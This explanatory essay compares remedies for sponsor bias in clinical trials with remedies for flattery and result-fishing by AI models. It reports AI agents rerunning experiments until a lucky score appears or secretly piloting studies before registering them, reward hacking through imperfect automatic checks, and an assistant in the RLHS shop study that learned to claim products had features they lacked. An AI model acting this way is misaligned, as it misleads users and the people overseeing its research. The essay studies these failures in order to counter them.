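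| Part of the plan | Example | What it helps to expose |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The new method scores higher than the old one | A prediction made up to fit the result |
| Measure | The average score on one named benchmark | A choice of whichever benchmark looks best |
| Stopping rule | Five runs of each method, then stop | Reruns until a lucky score appears |
| Exclusions | Leave out only runs that crash | Disappointing runs dismissed as faulty |

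The computer system would then log every run, and the agent's report would have to account for all of them. This would have exposed the reruns in Epoch AI's experiment. A plan to report the average of all runs would also have removed the benefit of a lucky run.

The stopping rule matters even if the agent never repeats a run. Suppose it tests a useless method on ten equal batches of data, recalculates the p-value after each batch and stops as soon as the value falls below 0.05. Its chance of a false success is then about 19%, not 5%, even though every number in its report could be correct.

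In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) proposes a detailed version of such a plan. It is designed for experiments on AI agents, such as tests of whether models share human biases, but much of it would also suit research that agents carry out. Researchers would record the exact model version, the full prompts, the settings, the number of retries allowed and how refusals are treated. If another model scores the answers, they would also fix its version and instructions. Plans could allow later changes, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy exceeds 90%, as long as the rules for them were set in advance.

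To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number seen beforehand. The simulation covered 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices. Some combinations showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and others showed the reverse. A researcher could therefore pick three models that agree and present them as a check on one another, even though most of the combinations would have given a different result.

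Some researchers think registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, but Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it more necessary, because cost no longer limits the search for a pleasing result. Publishing the code isn't enough, since it lets others repeat the final experiment but doesn't reveal the abandoned ones. These arguments are convincing, but the paper doesn't test whether filing a plan changes what researchers report. In the social sciences, registered studies report smaller effects and more null results, although careful researchers may also be more likely to register. GPT-5.6 Sol's registered project for Kirgis and colleagues also ended in a negative finding, but one project can't show that registration caused that result.

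### What an agent could still get away with

The obvious way to cheat is to run the experiments first and then register the one with the best result. A drug company can hardly rehearse a phase III trial in secret, but an AI agent could rehearse a whole study for a few cents. In his template, Vaccaro asks researchers to disclose their pilot runs and confirm that they haven't begun collecting data, but acknowledges that dishonest researchers can lie. For an agent, it would be safer if the computer system automatically recorded every run in a log the agent can't edit.

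Even if an agent secretly tried out its experiment before registering it, registration would still expose some chance findings, as long as the agent had to collect new data. If one of 20 prompts with no real effect happened to produce a significant result, it would have only about a 2.5% chance of doing so again in the same direction. But if the agent found a prompt that reliably favours its client's product, the registered run would confirm the result, even though it might be false for most other prompts.

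An agent analysing existing data may have looked at the results before filing its plan. The client could prevent this by withholding the outcomes until the plan is filed, but an agent that knows a famous dataset from its training might still remember what others found.

Somebody would also need to check a register of AI experiments. When nobody checks, sponsors may file documents without results, as some did in Europe. Checking should be easier than in medicine, because software can count the logged runs and compare the reported measure with the planned one, while Goldacre and colleagues had to compare trials paper by paper. Software wouldn't catch everything, since the model that Luo and colleagues tested still misjudged some papers when it had the logs and code. Vague plans would also be a problem, because an agent whose plan is to "evaluate performance" can report almost anything.

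Most requests to AI models don't involve experiments. A user who wants an opinion on a business plan has no hypothesis to register and no runs to count, so a log would contain only the model's flattering answer. Even in research, an agent could register an easy benchmark and a badly tuned rival method, report every run, and still reach the conclusion its client wanted.

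## Does taking design and analysis out of the sponsor's hands work?

Registration makes a company state its plans for a trial, but the company still chooses the design and analysis. Structural remedies take some of those decisions away, for example by having a public body pay for the trial or an outside statistician analyse it. Medicine has tried several of these remedies, mostly without measuring whether they reduced bias. The best experiment on the general idea was about factory pollution in India.

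### What sponsors do with their control

For *Influence and management of conflicts of interest in randomised clinical trials* (2020), Østengaard, Lundh and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers who had worked on a median of 37.5 trials each. Eight believed that a conflict of interest had led someone to try to influence a trial they were involved in.

Some of the sponsors' attempts to interfere came at the design stage, such as proposing a comparator that doctors no longer considered the best treatment. Others came when the results looked bad. In one case, the safety board stopped a trial because the drug was harmful, and the company then refused to hand over the database. Another company looked early at data it wasn't supposed to see, found the results disappointing, and withdrew its support for the follow-up.

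The researchers have developed defences. Some insist on a contract that gives them a copy of the whole database. Some let the company correct facts in a draft but not change the interpretation. Others exclude the company from design, analysis and writing. One refuses to join "rent-a-doc trials", the researcher's term for trials in which the company writes the protocol, analyses the data and gives the investigators finished tables.

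These defences only help once somebody has decided to run a trial. One interviewee thought conflicts of interest matter most "in deciding which studies get done", because companies won't pay for some of the trials that doctors need.

Some of the problems did not come from companies, so removing companies from the trials would not have prevented them. Government departments wanted the right to veto papers on trials of their policies. At several hospitals, surgeons who believed in a new procedure opened the randomisation envelopes early and gave the new treatment to younger patients.

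The interviews can't show how common any of this is. Only 20 of the 52 researchers invited took part, and Østengaard and colleagues found most of them through personal contacts and recommendations.

### A public trial of the schizophrenia drugs

Schizophrenia drugs were an obvious case for a public trial, because each company's drug tended to win in the company's own trials. The US National Institute of Mental Health paid for one, CATIE (Clinical Antipsychotic Trials of Intervention Effectiveness), and its main results came out in 2005. The companies donated their drugs and advised on the dose of their own product, but had no other part in the design or analysis. Heres and colleagues later proposed a similar arrangement for head-to-head trials.

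CATIE randomly assigned 1,493 patients with chronic schizophrenia to one of four newer drugs or to perphenazine, a cheap drug from the 1950s. The main outcome was how long patients stayed on the drug, which reflects how well it works and how well they tolerate it.

| Drug | Patients who stopped taking it within 18 months |
|---|---|
| Olanzapine | 64% |
| Risperidone | 74% |
| Perphenazine | 75% |
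| Ziprasidone | 79% |
| Quetiapine | 82% |

Olanzapine did best, although its lead over perphenazine and ziprasidone was not significant once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. It also caused the most weight gain.

In CATIE, olanzapine, risperidone and quetiapine finished in the same order as in the 2009 meta-analysis of head-to-head trials. CATIE therefore contradicted many of the companies' abstracts, but not their pooled data. More surprisingly, perphenazine did about as well as three newer drugs that cost far more. Companies had mostly compared their new drugs with haloperidol, an older drug that is more likely to cause stiffness and tremor, and they had little to gain from a comparison with perphenazine.

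Critics disputed CATIE's design even though the trial was publicly funded. They thought it favoured olanzapine because doctors could give up to 30 mg a day, more than the usual maximum of 20 mg. Some patients also happened to be assigned the drug they were already taking, which helped olanzapine and risperidone because more patients had entered the trial on those two. A single trial can't show how much public funding reduces bias, but CATIE shows that a public funder may ask a useful question that companies have not asked.

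### A levy on drug promotion

Since 2005, drug companies operating in Italy have had to contribute 5% of their yearly spending on promotion to a national fund. The Italian Medicines Agency uses the fund for research of limited commercial interest, so the companies don't choose the projects they pay for.

*Italian program for independent research on drugs* (Traversa, Masiero and colleagues, 2016) followed up 62 projects on rare diseases that the fund had supported between 2005 and 2007. Of these, 39 were randomised trials, and 22 of those compared the treatment with another active treatment rather than with placebo or no treatment.

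One trial compared two sources of factor VIII, the clotting protein that people with haemophilia A lack. Patients may develop antibodies that stop the treatment from working. Among 251 previously untreated patients, those given the genetically engineered version developed these antibodies at nearly twice the rate of those given the far cheaper version made from donated plasma. A company selling the engineered version would have had little reason to pay for this trial.

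Twelve of the published projects reached firm conclusions about existing treatments, and six of those were unfavourable. This is encouraging, but Traversa and colleagues relied on the papers' own conclusions and had no company trials of the same treatments for comparison. The study is good evidence that the fund produced useful research, but not that the research was less biased than company trials.

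Public money also didn't guarantee publication. The contracts committed researchers to publishing, but by November 2015, 39 of the 62 projects had published a paper. These included 18 of the 23 uncontrolled studies but only 21 of the 39 randomised trials. Some projects were still running, and Traversa and colleagues consider the overall rate high compared with similar surveys.

The programme was on hold in 2016 but has since resumed. De Paola, Galliccia and colleagues (2026), who work at the agency that runs it, report in *Rare disease clinical trials in Italy (2022–May 2026)* that the fund supported 282 studies between 2005 and 2018 and offered another €17.8 million in 2025. The levy has risen by a further 2%. Even so, companies sponsor the vast majority of Italy's rare-disease trials, and non-commercial research has been shrinking. A fund of this size can fill gaps, but most of the evidence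 will still come from companies. The fund would also have to avoid favouring researchers who had produced more because of company money, which was the problem in Holman and Bruner's simulation.

### JAMA's independent statisticians

In July 2005 *JAMA*, a leading American medical journal, began to require that academic statisticians independently analyse any company-sponsored trial it published. Companies still controlled the design, but the rule should have made it harder to count the wrong patients or pick an analysis that looked favourable by chance.

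*JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies after Introducing a Requirement* (Wager, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2010) counted the randomised trials in *JAMA* and two rival journals in the three years before and after the rule. In the table, "industry" includes trials for which a company supplied only drugs or equipment, and "other" includes a few with unclear funding.

| Journal | Industry trials, before | Industry trials, after | Other trials, before | Other trials, after |
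|---|---|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* | 107 | 63 | 71 | 70 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 155 | 196 | 103 | 80 |
| *The Lancet* | 106 | 129 | 93 | 81 |

Almost all the trials *JAMA* lost were industry trials, while its rivals gained industry trials. This fits rumours at the time that some companies would boycott the journal. If they did, the rule may have protected *JAMA*'s readers only by driving those trials to other journals.

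The breakdown by funding source fits a boycott less well. Trials funded entirely by industry fell only from 49 to 39, while those with joint funding fell from 23 to 5. Academic statisticians already analysed most of the jointly funded trials, so the rule should have affected those least. Wager and colleagues could not see which papers companies had submitted, so they couldn't tell whether submissions had fallen or the editors had rejected more.

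They also did not check whether the analyses had improved. *JAMA* dropped the rule in 2013 after finding no significant change in study results, according to *Factors influencing the statistical planning, design, conduct, analysis and reporting of trials*, a systematic review. That could mean the companies' analyses had been sound all along, but it could also mean that companies had taken their doubtful trials to other journals, or had become more careful because they knew an outsider would look.

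More recent evidence also suggests that the choice of analyst matters less than one might think. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 trials, 409 of them with industry funding. The conclusions favoured the sponsor in 114 of the 123 industry-funded trials with only company analysts (92.7%) and in 250 of the other 286 (87.4%). The odds ratio was 1.8, with an interval from 0.9 to 3.9, so there may be no difference.

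The comparison is also a weak test of independent analysis. The second group includes trials analysed jointly by company and outside analysts, and some for which no analyst was reported. Heavily cited trials probably tend to have striking results, and when nearly nine in ten are favourable, a difference between the groups would be hard to see.

Siena and colleagues think sponsors' influence lies more in trial design and the interpretation of results. If a trial tests the company's drug against too low a dose of the comparison drug, an independent statistician can only confirm that the company's drug beat that low dose.

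### Randomising who pays the auditor

None of these medical remedies was tested in a randomised trial, but Duflo's experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat did test a remedy for a similar conflict of interest that way. Factories there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator, so an auditor who reported high readings risked losing the client.

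Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on 473 plants and randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the measurements. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average, which usually wasn't.
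- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

The old system worked badly. For one air pollutant, auditors reported only 7% of plants above the legal limit, while engineers who repeated the measurements found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, about 29 in 100 audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. Under the new system the figure was about 5 in 100, a fall of roughly 80%.

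Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. So the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The estimate falls to 0.11 if the most extreme readings are capped, and the share of plants within the legal limits did not clearly rise. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

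Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements, and without repeat checks a plant could still bribe its auditor. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

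This is strong evidence that the same people report more truthfully when the party they are judging no longer picks and pays them. Drug companies also choose and pay the contract research organisations that run many of their trials. In a comparable reform, a public body would assign the contractors, pay them from a common fund and recheck a sample of their records.

But the auditors were making up numbers, and an engineer could catch them by repeating the measurements with the same equipment about ten days later. A weak comparator involves no false numbers, so repeating a trial's measurements would not expose it.

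### Rewarding correct answers

A developer can make a similar change to preference training by taking control of the reward away from people who judge answers by whether they like them. For proofs and computer programs, an automatic check can set the reward instead. Giving the same judges new instructions is a milder step, and badly written instructions can themselves encourage flattery.

The reward then depends on whoever designed the check. Many checks measure only a stand-in for what the developer wants, just as heart drugs were judged before CAST by how well they suppressed irregular heartbeats rather than by whether they prevented deaths. For example, a program can pass every test its developer wrote and still fail when a customer enters an unusual date.

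Even with a good check, most of the rewarded answers can be wrong if the task is hard enough. Suppose a check passes every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones.

| Attempts that are correct | Passing answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 17% |

When a model rarely solves a problem, most of its rewards go to wrong answers that pass the check. Training then makes whatever got those answers past the check more common, so a check's errors are most worrying on problems at the edge of the model's ability.

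Correctness in one area also may not carry over to another. OLMo 3's largest late increase in siding with users' opinions came during a stage of training on checkable rewards. And no program can check whether a business plan is good or whether someone behaved badly in a quarrel, the sort of questions where flattery is most likely.

### Rating advice after the consequences are known

A user's opinion might be a better guide if it came later. Someone who has just read cheerful advice about a television may be delighted with the advice but feel differently about it when the television arrives.

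*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated shop. A customer needs a feature, such as a very high screen resolution, but only the assistant can see which of three products has it. The customer asks questions, then buys one or nothing. Another language model played the customers whose ratings trained the assistant.

In the standard version, the simulated customer rated the assistant straight after the conversation. In the hindsight version, the customer first learned how the purchase had turned out. The difference is in which prediction of the outcome affects the rating:

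- immediate rating: the value of the outcome that the customer expects after talking to the assistant
- hindsight rating: the value of the outcome that a separate simulation produces

The assistant can raise the first by making the customer too optimistic, but this can't raise the second unless the simulation treats the assistant's claims as facts. Liang and colleagues point out that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, because its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant said.

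A score measured how well the customer actually did. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scores 0.8. During standard training, customers' ratings rose while this score fell. The assistant had learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

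The researchers then tested the trained assistants with 200 people. Each person received a shopping task and rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
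| Average score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choice to keep or return the item | 64% | 23% |

The first row may be the most important. People liked the two assistants about equally at the time, although one gave them much worse advice. A developer that relied on immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one.

This is good evidence for hindsight in a simple shop, where the truth can be looked up in a product table. The participants weren't spending their own money, and the assistants were small models. For a business plan, the simulation would have to predict years of events. If it overestimated how often new restaurants succeed, training would reward the model for encouraging people to open them. The model would have no incentive to mislead the user about the outcome, but its advice could still be wrong. Liang and colleagues acknowledge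 that a simple simulation may not be enough where consequences unfold in several stages.

Hindsight can also be incomplete. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more before giving their second rating, so that rating could fail to reflect that the assistant had talked them out of a good purchase. A developer that collects ratings after a week will also miss harms that take a year to appear, as a short drug trial would. Waiting for real consequences would avoid the need for a simulation, but it would be slow, and some users would suffer the harm the training was supposed to prevent.

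### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose keeping the usual reward but subtracting something when the model agrees with a user who is wrong:

corrected reward = r − λA

This applies only to prompts in which the user holds a false belief. As before, r is the reward model's score. A is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the penalty. For each prompt, the right size is

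λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

Here β is the strength of optimisation, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the original model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its other answers. Training would give an agreeing answer m₁/m₀ times as much weight as a correction, and the penalty exactly cancels that advantage.

In the earlier example, agreeing answers scored 0.5 and corrections scored 0, so the formula gives agreeing answers a penalty of 0.5. Both kinds of answer now score 0, so agreement stays at its original 40% however strong the training is.

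In the variation where one agreeing answer in ten scored −7, the formula gives 0.39 at β = 1 and 0.47 at β = 4, but a developer looking at average scores would see no need for a penalty.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case, this penalty stops training from making the model agree with a false belief more often than it did before. It also changes the result of ordinary training less than any other method that achieves this, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If ordinary training would have reduced agreement, the penalty is zero.

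The penalty guarantees only that agreement will not rise. A model that agreed with 40% of false claims before training may still agree with 40% afterwards. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in three open models predated preference training, and the penalty would leave that part in place. It also doesn't reward truth, since an answer that replaces the user's mistake with a different one avoids the penalty too.

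To penalize a model for agreeing with users who are wrong, the developer has to know which users are wrong. On general-knowledge questions, the developer can add a false belief to a question whose answer is known. The developer might hope that this also makes the model less deferential elsewhere. When nobody knows the answer, the developer can't tell whether agreement deserves a penalty.

Penalizing agreement by mistake could do serious harm. Suppose a user is right, the original model agrees 90% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement and disagreement equally. If the developer applies a penalty of 0.5 to agreement at β = 4, agreement falls to 55%. The model would then contradict or evade a correct user almost half the time. This might look like independence in a test that counted only how often the model disagreed.

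The developer also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, such as another language model that reads each answer. Users often imply their beliefs instead of stating them, and a model can support a belief by choosing which facts to mention. Under strong training, a model might learn to agree in ways the detector misses. It could stop saying "you're right" but give three reasons for the user's view and none against.

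Working out a separate penalty for every prompt would also take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single λ for all prompts with false beliefs. This keeps agreement from rising on average, but agreement could still rise on some topics and fall on others. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy when the system picked the best of several answers. Shapira and colleagues have not tested their own version, so it is unclear whether its smaller change to training would preserve more of the model's usefulness than a cruder penalty.
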